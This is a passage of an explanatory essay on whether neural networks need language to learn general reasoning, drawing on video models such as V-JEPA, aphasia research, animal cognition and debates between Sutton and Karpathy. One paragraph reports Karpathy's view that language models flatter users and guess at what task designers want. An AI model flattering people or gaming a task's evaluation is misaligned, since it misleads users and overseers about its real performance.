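The video also contains more information, such as the thief's coat and the way the lock broke. But a realistic video has to show such details even when its maker only wants to report the theft, whereas a sentence includes them only if the writer adds them.

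The bicycle example quantifies Levine's point that most of the error in a video comes from details nobody cares about. If the thief is cutting the lock, and it is equally likely to break or hold, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. A network that learned enough about locks and tools to foresee the outcome would remove that bit. If there are 192 bits to predict in total, this is an improvement of about half a percent, and training has a fair chance of finding it. If there are 12 million, the network can gain far more by modelling leaves, shadows and camera shake.

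File sizes are only a rough guide to how much there is to predict. A film of a blank wall has as many possible next frames as a film of a crowd, but its next frame is much easier to predict. Rothschild accepts that the difficulty depends on how probable the possibilities are, not how many there are. The bicycle calculation therefore illustrates the difference between text and video but doesn't measure how much easier it is to learn from text.

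Chess notation is even more compact than English, but it is too narrow to support general reasoning. "Nf3" records a knight's move in three characters, but the notation can't record that a player is exhausted or that a bottle cap is standing in for a missing knight. A network trained on the notation of every game ever played would learn a lot about chess but nothing about tiredness or bottle caps. Video can show almost anything, but it includes too much detail. According to Rothschild, natural language is unusual in being both compact and general.

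The psychologist Steven Pinker argues instead that people leave things out when they speak because speech is slow and listeners have short attention spans. Connections inside one head are fast, so in his view people would not need to compress a thought in order to think it. Rothschild replies that leaving things out also helps with inference. If you know that it is raining and that you are outside without a hat or umbrella, you can infer that your head will get wet. Knowing the position of every raindrop would make this harder to work out.

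This plausibly explains why text is such good training material, but the explanation isn't specific to language. If the benefit comes from discarding irrelevant detail, a network that learned to discard such detail by itself should benefit too. Rothschild agrees that networks can form their own abstractions, and thinks text helps by providing abstractions ready-made. Premise 3 is therefore a reason to expect premise 2 to become false once somebody finds a good way for networks to form abstractions from pictures or video.

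### Do language models reason or only arrange words?

Premise 1, that language models reason across many domains, is now the easiest to defend. In 2024 Rothschild conceded that models were poor at logic, mathematics and long arguments, but they now prove theorems.

To answer the objection that a language model works in only one domain, language, Rothschild imagines a chatbot that is fluent but foolish. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but useless. Since a chatbot could master language and still reason this badly, the sensible answers that real models give must require more than fluency.

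Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubts that this extra ability amounts to understanding the world. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, he considers the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model could reject it by treating "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories, with a rule that lets apples be in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such rules for every sensible sentence without representing size.

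Spiegel's evidence includes a network trained on records of Othello games. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which suggested that it had learned a model of the game. But it had also learned shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 had not appeared in the record before A4.

Rothschild can accept all of this, because the definition of domain-general reasoning concerns the quality of the inferences, not the mechanism behind them. The distinction between the two kinds of mechanism is also doubtful. Few people have written about whether a cello fits through a letterbox, so a model that judges this correctly needs general rules that rank objects by size, and having such rules is most of what it means to know how big things are.

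Spiegel's other argument limits premise 1 more seriously. Many physical tasks can't be reduced to manipulating symbols. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. A system that reasons well about every subject people write about could therefore still be unable to do such tasks.

### What a network learned from video alone

In 2024 Rothschild wrote that no neural network had learned intuitive physics (the everyday expectation that objects don't vanish or change shape), causal reasoning and the behaviour of agents just by training on videos. The claim about intuitive physics needed revising within months.

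Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that trains on video without any text. During training, the software hides part of each video. A network called the encoder converts the visible part into lists of numbers, and a second network uses them to predict the encoder's numbers for the hidden part:

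error = distance between the predicted numbers and the encoder's numbers for the hidden part

The system doesn't have to predict pixels. Because the encoder is also trained, it can reduce the error by leaving out anything that is impossible to predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. It could also eliminate the error by giving every video the same numbers, but those numbers would reveal nothing about the videos. To prevent this, the target numbers come from a slowly updated average of the encoder's earlier versions, which the training step doesn't adjust directly.

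The test came from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. V-JEPA processed pairs of videos that were the same except that one showed an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's prediction error throughout each video and counted a pair as correct if the error was larger for the impossible one. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on one collection of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third.

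A network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than networks with random weights. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two older language models that could process video but had to say in words which video was impossible. The comparison with the pixel predictor is more informative, although that network also had different training data. It suggests that the need to predict every detail, rather than the absence of words, was the obstacle to learning from video. This supports Rothschild's explanation of why abstraction matters and weakens the case that the abstraction has to come from language.

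V-JEPA didn't need much data either. A version trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of tutorial videos was right more than 70% of the time on every property tested. Another version, trained only on short clips of simple movements such as throwing something, stayed close to chance, even though the clips totaled 168 hours. So the content of the videos mattered as well as the amount. People who film a cooking lesson point the camera at what matters and try to make it clear, so tutorials may contain some of the human selection that Levine finds in text.

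V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other. It processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and takes no actions of its own. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also questions whether visual data is enough.

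### From watching to acting

V-JEPA's successor can control a robot arm. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, again without language. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's position and movements. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's representation of what the camera would show after a given movement.

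To use it, someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The software then chooses a movement as follows:

1. Generate many random sequences of movements.
2. Predict the result of each sequence.
3. Keep the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the picture of the goal, generate new ones similar to them, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first movement of the best plan, look at the new camera image, and start again.

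The arm could pick up and put down objects in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Assran and colleagues had not trained it on those tasks or rewarded it for succeeding at them. In simple reaching tests, it came within 4 centimetres of the target.

This is real planning without language, but people did part of it. For tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they supplied the final picture and two intermediate ones, the first showing the arm holding the object and the second showing the object near its destination. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. So people made the causal inference that you have to grasp a cup before you can move it.

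V-JEPA 2 also learned something about how people behave. With a small additional network trained on labelled examples, it could predict what a person in a kitchen video would do next. The right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, which was 44% better than the previous record. The system comes closer than V-JEPA to covering the domains that Rothschild lists, but only with separate additions for separate tasks. Nothing shows that it can combine what it learned about the arm with what it learned about the cook. Assran and colleagues added a language model so that the system could answer questions about videos.

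*World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, describes this approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. But training selects only for what is predictable. It can therefore favor the second hand of a clock, which is perfectly predictable but hardly ever matters, over whether the person at the door is angry, which matters a great deal but may be hard to predict. Because people select what to write about, text may have an advantage that no amount of video can make up for. However, a robot with goals of its own would have a reason to track whatever affects those goals, even if nobody had named it.

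### Video models that also learned from text

More capable video systems exist, but language played a part in training them. Veo 3, a video generator that Google released in 2025, takes a picture and a written instruction and produces an eight-second video that starts from the picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it 62 kinds of visual task and measured its performance more carefully on seven others, generating 18,384 videos in all. Nobody had trained Veo specifically for these tasks, but it could outline objects, show which things float, and move a red circle through a maze to a green one. In mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, it found a legal route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

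Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to a chain of thought. A video model draws one frame after another, so each position of the circle becomes part of the input for the next. If the comparison is right, a system can do at least some step-by-step reasoning in pictures.

Veo is nevertheless a poor counterexample to premise 2, the claim that systems without language training don't reason generally. It follows written instructions, so it must have learned how words relate to pictures. A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the solutions to some tasks, such as Sudoku, probably came from that model. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve the mazes and symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so Veo's video component must have helped solve those.

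The symmetry task resembles an ARC puzzle. Veo had to complete a coloured pattern by reflecting it across a vertical line, and an answer counted only if every cell was right. It did much better than Veo 2 and a leading image editor, but it had been told to reflect the pattern. In a separate test, Veo had to work out from one example how an object had changed, then change another object in the same way. It could do this for changes of colour and size, but for reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, Veo seems to have been able to reflect a pattern when told to in words, but not to infer a reflection from an example, as ARC requires.

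In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on controlled mixtures of text and video, which gives better evidence about what each contributes. In one experiment, a network received four frames from a robot's camera and an instruction to move, and had to predict the next view. Half of its training data consisted of such navigation examples. The other half was more navigation examples, text, captioned images, captioned video, or plain video. Plain video improved the predictions most, more than text and even more than the extra navigation examples.

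Other results from the same work favour text. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made the network better at generating images, but adding visual data made little difference to how well it predicted text. Tong and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the image tests use written prompts. All of these networks also trained on some text, if only the instructions to the robot, and the standard version used an image encoder that had learned from captions.

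Tong and colleagues also measured how much data each medium requires. The best amount of text to train on grows in proportion to *C* to the power 0.53, where *C* is the amount of computation, and the best amount of visual data grows in proportion to *C* to the power 0.63. With 100 times the computation, a developer should use about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data. The ratio of visual data to text would need to be 51 times as high for a network with a trillion parameters as for one with 1 billion. A network design that activates only some of its parameters at a time halved the difference between how fast the ideal network size grows for text and for vision. These figures fit Rothschild's view that learning from video is harder, but they don't show that it is impossible.

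### What would refute the argument

Rothschild presents premise 2 as an empirical claim and names three kinds of result that would refute it. None of them has clearly occurred.

| Result that would refute the claim | Closest result | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A video system with no language training continues videos in ways that show strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers | V-JEPA 2 | It shows simple physical prediction and some anticipation of human actions, over short periods |
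| A game-playing system learns new video and board games as quickly as people do | Language models on ARC-AGI-3 | They trained on text |
| A system without language performs any task that seems to need strong general reasoning | Wordless networks on ARC puzzles | The puzzles may not need general reasoning |

The last condition is the vaguest. Chess once seemed to need general intelligence, until specialist programs began to win, and the same could happen with any single task that a wordless system learns. A fairer test would use a range of tasks from different domains, including some that combine domains, with the tasks chosen before anyone has built a system that can do them.

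It is also unclear how much the absence of a counterexample shows. Companies that build large video models have a strong reason to include text, because customers want to type a description of what they'd like to see. Most other wordless networks have a narrow purpose, such as recognizing faces, and nobody expects them to reason about anything else. Rothschild replies that wordless networks' lack of general reasoning isn't just a side effect of narrow design, since game playing and video prediction have been major areas of research for years. A person can become competent at a new video game quickly, while game-playing networks have needed hundreds of hours of practice on each game.

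According to a note added to the essay in 2026, systems such as V-JEPA 2 would deserve discussion but would not significantly change the basic argument. That seems right for the claim that wordless systems lack general reasoning, but V-JEPA 2 seems to weaken the essay's explanation of why they lack it, because it shows that a network can learn to ignore irrelevant detail without words.

### People who reason without language

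Evidence from people appears to count against the idea that reasoning needs language. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. If people reasoned in language, those with severe aphasia should lose the ability to reason. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that they do not. They describe a double dissociation, in which either thought or language can survive when the other is badly damaged. MIT News also quotes a finding from their field that the brain's language mechanisms are not really active when people think.

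Studies of patients have had mixed results. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients who didn't. In one test, patients put pictures in order to tell a story. Those with aphasia got 35% of the available points and the others got 61%. On a face-matching test, which takes little reasoning, the groups scored about the same, 81% and 84%.

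However, the patients with aphasia had more than four times as much damaged brain tissue on average. The statistical analysis adjusted for this, but such adjustments are imperfect when the groups differ so much. Speech comprehension was also only weakly correlated with scores on the story test (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in them. Only five of the 37 patients with aphasia scored low enough for their age to count as significantly impaired on that test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning stops without language, though many of the 37 had fairly mild aphasia.

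Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated for decades. She first encountered language at 32, when she received hearing aids, and she learned only a limited amount. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly on the picture stories and on Raven's Matrices, a set of wordless pattern puzzles somewhat like ARC's. One person can't settle the matter, particularly someone who had presumably also missed most ordinary schooling. But her case raises the question of whether people need language to develop reasoning in the first place. Studies of aphasia can't answer that, because someone who loses language at 60 has already spent decades learning through it.

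Reasoning in language is therefore different from learning to reason from language. Research on aphasia mainly concerns the first, while premise 2 is about the second. The closest machine equivalent of aphasia would be a network trained on text and pictures, with the parts that handle text then disabled. If it could still solve picture puzzles, that would show that it doesn't need words while it reasons, but not whether it could have learned to reason without text.

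People also start with much more than a network does. They have core knowledge of objects and agents from early on, and they spend years seeing and handling things. Animals also reason about objects and agents, without words. A network has to get such abstractions from its training data. So the neural networks we currently know how to build might need language to reason, even if people don't.

Rothschild accepts that language may be unnecessary for every form of thought anyone has tested, and claims only that it makes some inferences much easier. With numbers, for example, language extends an ability that was already there. Research on children and adults suggests that people can grasp quantities up to three and the idea of "more" without words, but seem to need a system of counting symbols to understand exact quantities such as four or five.

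*Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull's 2024 reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, proposes that language isn't for anything, much as art isn't, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing ones people already have. This is a conjecture from linguistic theory and aesthetics. Even if it were true, it would be about human minds and would leave open what a network can learn from video.

### Is language simpler than intelligence?

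Language models also bear on the older question of whether intelligence has a simple core, as arithmetic does. Someone who understands addition can build a calculator that adds any two numbers without teaching it millions of separate sums. If intelligence were like that, language would be one of its many products, and we would expect engineers to discover the core first and fluent conversation to follow from it.

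Engineers built systems that converse fluently without ever finding a simple principle of intelligence, and those systems turned out to be good at many other things. This is some evidence that language is simpler than intelligence. On this view, "intelligence" is a name for a large collection of abilities that includes language, so it is not surprising that people managed to build language ability before all the others. If a civilization has written down most of its knowledge, including its rules for good reasoning, learning its language may be one of the best ways to acquire the other abilities.

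The first of two good replies is that being able to build something doesn't show how complicated it is. A language model that has learned to add is far more complicated than addition, and studying the model would be a poor way to learn what addition is. Intelligence could likewise be much simpler than the networks that display it.

The other reply is that intelligence may have a simple core that is easier to learn from text than to find from scratch. If text is an indirect scan of human brains, as Levine thinks, training on it could recover that core.

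Much of this disagreement arises because "simple" can mean either short to describe or easy to find. A program of 1,000 bits would fit in two lines of text, but there are about 10 to the power of 301 programs of that length, far too many to try. Text may make the search feasible because a network gets feedback on every token and can improve gradually, instead of having to find the right program all at once. The order in which engineers built things is therefore evidence of which route was easier with the data they had, but much weaker evidence about whether a short description of intelligence exists. If one does, a system that reached it by another route could reason without training on text.

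## How animals learn, and how language models differ

Animals get their abilities without any text. A squirrel finds food, avoids hawks and remembers where it buried its nuts, although nobody has explained any of this to it. So at least some intelligence doesn't depend on language. Engineers may still be unable to build such an intelligence, because animals learn differently from neural networks and are born with more built in.

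### What animal learning consists of

People who want AI to learn more like an animal usually mean several things at once. Animals learn from the consequences of their own actions, so a squirrel that falls short of a branch jumps differently next time. Animals also keep learning all their lives. Innate drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity make some outcomes better for them than others. They also start life with evolved senses, reflexes and brain wiring.

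| | Animal | Pretraining on text | Post-training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its own actions | Yes | No | Yes, mostly on set tasks |
| Keeps learning | All its life | Until training ends | Until training ends |
| Standard of success | Innate drives | Probability given to the next token | Score from a person or program |
| Starting point | Evolved brain | Random weights | Pretrained network |

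During pretraining, a network's predictions don't affect which token comes next. If it gives "Black" a low probability after "The Danube flows into the", its weights change, but the next token is still "Black". Post-training by reward is closer to how animals learn, because the model's own outputs determine its score.

A released model can still adapt within a conversation, since everything in its input affects what it writes. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel compares how much one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores per token in its weights and in its working memory:

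```
Weights          70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens  =  0.07 bits
Working memory   320 kilobytes × 8                          =  2.6 million bits
```

The second figure is about 35 million times the first. This ratio compares storage rather than learning, because a token doesn't carry millions of bits of information. But it helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its input. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. The working memory is sharper but lasts only as long as the conversation, unless software saves notes for the next one. A model with fixed weights therefore has to look up what a client likes each time, while an employee gradually learns it.

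### Sutton's case against starting from text

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial, error and reward), thinks AI should learn the way animals do from the beginning. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions better than others, and a learner finds out which ones are better by acting. Sutton argues that a system trained to imitate text has no goal and gets no feedback of this kind.

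In Sutton's terms, a pretrained model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. If someone asks it how to stop a tap dripping, it predicts a person's reply. If the advice is bad, the tap goes on dripping, but nothing in the model changes as a result.

Patel objected that next-token prediction also involves predicting something and learning from the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world responds. But text contains many reports of what happened next, which makes this distinction less sharp. For example, a repair forum post might report that someone replaced the washer and the drip stopped. A pretrained network can't try a different washer and see what happens, so it has to rely on whatever people happened to try and report.

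Many researchers think pretraining on text gives a model reasonable first attempts, which training with reward can then improve. Sutton rejects this too. He argues that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is no truth to have a belief about. This seems to me the weakest step of his argument, because the goal can come later. A pretrained model already gives some solutions to a mathematics problem higher probabilities than others. Once a grader defines which solutions are correct, those probabilities are a first guess that training with reward can test and improve.

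When Patel pointed out that reward had already made language models very good at olympiad mathematics, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, whereas a learner has to observe people and taps to find out how they behave. This answer exempts from his criticism the subject in which combining text and reward has since had its greatest successes. It leaves open whether the combination will also work where feedback is slow and hard to get.

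Slow feedback is a problem for animals too, and Sutton's answer to it is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out and treats any change in that estimate as a small reward or punishment. Leaving out a factor that discounts later rewards, the signal is:

surprise = reward now + new estimate of future reward − old estimate

Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1 and estimates its chance of winning at 0.50. It captures a knight, and the estimate rises to 0.65. The game isn't over, so the program has received no reward yet, but the rise of 0.15 makes it more likely to make such captures. Sutton thinks someone building a company over ten years learns from signs of progress in much the same way. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, isn't convinced and suspects that people do something other than reinforcement learning over such long periods.

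Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) also argues from history that general methods which use growing computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. For example, AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, beat its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from them. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models in the same way. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero could play itself millions of times. Karpathy calls Go essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe and doubts that the method carries over to the messier real world.

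### Do children learn by imitation?

Patel objected that children imitate. Sutton disagreed, pointing out that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error.

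Part of the disagreement is about what "imitation" means. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* and in comments on a companion essay that imitation learning is central to language models and absent from human brains. Imitation here means that training directly adjusts the learner to produce the action it has observed. A language model can learn this way because its predictions and its actions have the same form. If it predicts that a person will write "Paris", it can write "Paris" itself.

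A child can expect to hear "spoon" without knowing how to say it. The child expects a sound, but saying the word takes movements of the tongue and lips that the child has to discover by babbling. Children do copy other people, but they have to want to, and they still have to find the movements themselves. Karpathy agrees that animals are never "teleoperated", and suggests that the closest exception is an adult holding a child's hand around a spoon, which is rare.

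So Henrich and Byrnes can both be right. People depend heavily on what others have worked out, but they don't acquire it the way models do in pretraining. Human culture is therefore a poor argument that pretraining is natural. Because people rely so much on others' knowledge, Sutton's squirrel is also a poor guide to how they learned to hunt seals.

### What evolution supplies

Karpathy's main reply to Sutton is that animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random until something earned a reward. Karpathy concludes that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest adjusts something powerful that was already there.

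Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to give billions of weights a useful starting point before learning by reward begins. He calls the resulting model a ghost rather than an animal, meaning an imperfect replica distilled from human documents. Further training might or might not make it more animal-like.

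Patel's objection to this comparison is that DNA is far too small to contain a trained brain. Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, and Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions a very loose estimate that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters. On those figures, the genome has one bit for about every 4,000 parameters. It can't specify each connection separately, so evolution must supply something more like a method of growing and learning than a store of knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge.

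Karpathy largely accepted this, and answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds internal procedures for recognizing and continuing patterns, including the ability to learn from examples in the input. Only the procedures resemble what evolution provides. Karpathy suspects that the facts hinder models, which rely on them when they should reason, and would like to remove them to leave a "cognitive core".

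If the core is what matters, then whether models borrow their reasoning from us depends on whether that core can develop without text. At least one small part of it can, because the networks that Lee and colleagues trained only on cellular automata developed units for copying earlier patterns.

Humans may also be a better example than the zebra, since human intelligence is what people most want to reproduce. Gwern points out that some prey animals get practice before birth by twitching in the womb, and that a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours after birth to begin crawling, which makes humans among the slowest starters. Our slow start fits better with the idea that evolution gave us a good way of learning than with the idea that it gave us finished skills.

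Karpathy's November 2025 post, *The space of minds*, adds that animals and language models would develop different minds even from a similar starting point, because different pressures shape them. Animals have to stay alive in a dangerous world among rivals and allies, which favours fear, curiosity and close attention to what others intend. Language models first have to imitate text, then earn rewards on chosen problems, and finally please enough users to do well in commercial comparisons. Karpathy thinks this explains why they guess at what a task's designer wants, why they flatter people, and why their abilities are so uneven, since a model can remain in use despite failing at many tasks, while an animal can die from failing at one.

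To survive, an animal has to be good at the broad but limited range of tasks its species actually meets. A squirrel, for example, doesn't need to be able to continue a number sequence. So the last point is overstated if it means that animals have to be good at everything.

### How much more language models read

The clearest difference between children and language models is how much language they need. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that people around a child say up to about a million words a month, and a tenth of that in places where adults say little to children. The table adds two newer models to Frank's figures, using Patel's number for Llama 3 and Alibaba's for Qwen3.

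| Learner | Language received | Multiple of the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 who hears little speech | 6 million words | 0.1 |
| Child of 5 who hears a lot | 60 million words | 1 |
| 20-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million words | 7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens | 8,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | 250,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | 600,000 |

Even assuming three tokens per word, Llama 3 was trained on more than 80,000 times as much language as the talkative family's five-year-old had heard. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That figure now looks low, since a person taking in a million words a month would need over 400,000 years to get through Llama 3's training text.

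Llama 3 also learned tax law and organic chemistry, which no five-year-old knows, so a fairer comparison would train the model on only as much language as a child gets. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on so little produced incoherent text at best, and repeated the point in August 2026. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Frank as saying that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words becomes "a nonsense generator".

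GPT-2 dates from 2019, however, and researchers have since tried harder to train models on less text. Wilcox et al. (2025) describe the BabyLM Challenge, a contest they helped to run, in which entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. The limits are 10 million or 100 million words, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The contest's tests concentrate on grammar and simple comprehension. In the first round, in 2023, the organizers found that the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on these tests. So the amount of language a child receives seems to be enough for a network to learn a good deal of grammar. Nobody has shown that it is enough for the kind of general reasoning that makes language models interesting.

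Frank offers three explanations for the gap, and all three may be partly right. Evolution may have given children a head start. Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. And adults talk with children, often in simple sentences about what is in front of them. Frank adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, because researchers give children easier tasks and more help.

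### Does rich sensory experience close the gap?

If we count everything a child senses, the gap shrinks to less than a factor of eight. At the video-call data rate used in the stolen bicycle example, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 8 trillion bytes in five years. Llama 3's training text is roughly 60 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token.

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, calls this explanation unconvincing because most sensory input is redundant. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives a huge number of bits, but nearly all of them are predictable from the moment before. Gwern also argues that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, even when they do worse at language tasks. If intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data, losing a major sense should damage it badly.

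Gwern is right about redundancy, and Tong and colleagues' finding that visual data made little difference to how well a network predicted text is further support. The argument from disability is weaker. A blind child can still handle a cup, drop it and hear it break, so the evidence shows only that no single sense is essential. All the senses together could still add a lot. The argument also doesn't address the quality of sensory data. Scientific American describes a network that learned the meanings of some words from one child's head-camera footage. This suggests that a modest amount of a child's experience can teach a lot, though it doesn't show how children learn those meanings.

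Gwern also doubts that children learn efficiently because they choose what to learn from. An ideal explorer would look for whatever was most informative, but children watch the same video hundreds of times. As for whether having a body helps, Gwern argues that training on robot data has not improved performance on other tasks, while robots have benefited from models trained on text.

### Gwern's proposal

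Gwern's own explanation is that language models memorize too well. A large model can memorize a page after one pass, which few people can do, yet it may then fail at something simple that the page should have taught it. Gwern suggests that memorizing is the easiest way to reduce the loss, and that once a network has found this solution, training does little to move it to a better one.

The main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network trained on an arithmetic problem soon memorized the answer to every training example but got nearly every new example wrong. Researchers kept training it, and after a long time it began to get the new examples right too. The training steadily penalized large weights, which memorizing requires, and the network eventually learned a general procedure that worked with smaller weights.

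To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern proposes to:

1. Build a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly over 100 trillion.
2. Train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

The high learning rates are supposed to throw the network out of solutions that rely on memorization, hence the term "catapulting", and the low rates let it settle into better ones. A huge network should help because it has more paths from one solution to another. Gwern predicts that such a network would perform badly for most of its training, remember few facts, and then suddenly improve on many tasks at once, somewhat as children do.

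Gwern presents this as a conjecture. Grokking is well established in tiny networks on narrow problems, but no one has shown that it would happen across a whole language. The proposed network would also be several times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A failed attempt would be hard to interpret, because training might have stopped too soon. Gwern therefore suggests starting with arithmetic and testing whether catapulting makes small models improve faster on the hardest 0.1% of problems, even if they do worse on the rest.

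If the experiment worked, the network would be a much better learner by Chollet's standard, since it would need far less experience. But it would still have learned from 100 million words that people wrote, so the experiment could show that a network can learn to reason from little text, but not that it can do so without any.

### What animals can do with abstract relations

Animals do learn without text, so it matters how abstract their reasoning gets. Psychologists often test this with relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair and has to choose the pair that shows the same relation:

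```
Sample      A A
Choices     B B    or    C D
```

The right choice is B B, because it and the sample are both pairs of identical items. If the sample were E F, the right choice would be C D. Since the sample shares no items with either choice, the animal can't succeed by looking for a familiar shape. ARC puzzles are similar, because the solver has to apply the rule to a grid with different contents.

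The psychologist David Premack reported in the 1980s that chimpanzees could match pairs of objects by whether the two objects in each pair were the same or different only after training in an artificial language of plastic symbols. In 1997, Thompson, Oden and Boysen tested three chimpanzees without language training and found that they did as well as Sarah, Premack's language-trained chimpanzee. The experimenters rewarded either choice, so the animals couldn't have learned the answers during the test. But all three had earlier learned to associate arbitrary symbols with abstract relations. Thompson and colleagues concluded that this experience mattered, rather than language itself.

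Baboons can manage without symbols, at least in some versions of the task. Fagot, Wasserman and Young trained two baboons in 2001 on displays of 16 pictures, either all the same or all different. Both learned to match the relation and could do it with new pictures. The difficulty is that a display of 16 different pictures also looks much more varied than one of 16 identical ones. A standard measure of variety is entropy:

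entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is each kind of picture's share of the display. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different ones have 4 bits. With only two pictures, the entropy is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the contrast is much smaller. The baboons' choices depended on entropy, which suggests they were judging how varied each display looked. The two people who took the same test behaved somewhat differently.

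In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that such results don't show reasoning about relations between relations, because an animal could simply judge how varied each display was and pick the choice with the closest amount of variety. In their view, many animals perceive relations, but only people reinterpret them as abstract roles that very different things can fill. For example, a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, although keys and tin openers look nothing alike. Sarah had solved analogies of this kind, but Penn and colleagues pointed out that no other animal had done so.

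Later experiments addressed some of the criticism. Fagot and Thompson reported in 2011 that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match displays of only two items, after thousands of trials. In 2015, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues tested two hooded crows that had been trained only to match identical cards, by colour, shape or number. When first given relational problems, the crows chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, compared with half by chance.

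The crows are better evidence than the baboons because they transferred what they had learned to a new kind of problem. But a pair of identical items has less variety than a pair of different ones, so Penn and colleagues' explanation remains possible. Ruling it out would require problems in which the right and wrong choices are equally varied and differ only in how their parts relate.

Young children find the task hard too. Christie and Gentner reported in 2014 that children under four failed it, and that words for the relations helped them but feedback at the start didn't. Together with the chimpanzees' symbols, this suggests that a label makes a relation easier to pick out and compare. That is a more modest role for language than supplying the ability to reason. ARC is also much harder than the animals' task. The crows chose between two cards based on one relation, while an ARC solver may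 have to find several relations, combine them in the right order and construct every cell of the answer.

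## Transformers that solve ARC puzzles without words

Small transformers trained only on coloured grids now solve about half of the original ARC puzzles. Mithil Vakde built one of the cheapest, describing a first version in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* in December 2025 and publishing a better one in 2026. The network has the same basic design as a language model and also learns by predicting the next token, so it gives some idea of what that design can learn without text.

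### From grids to tokens

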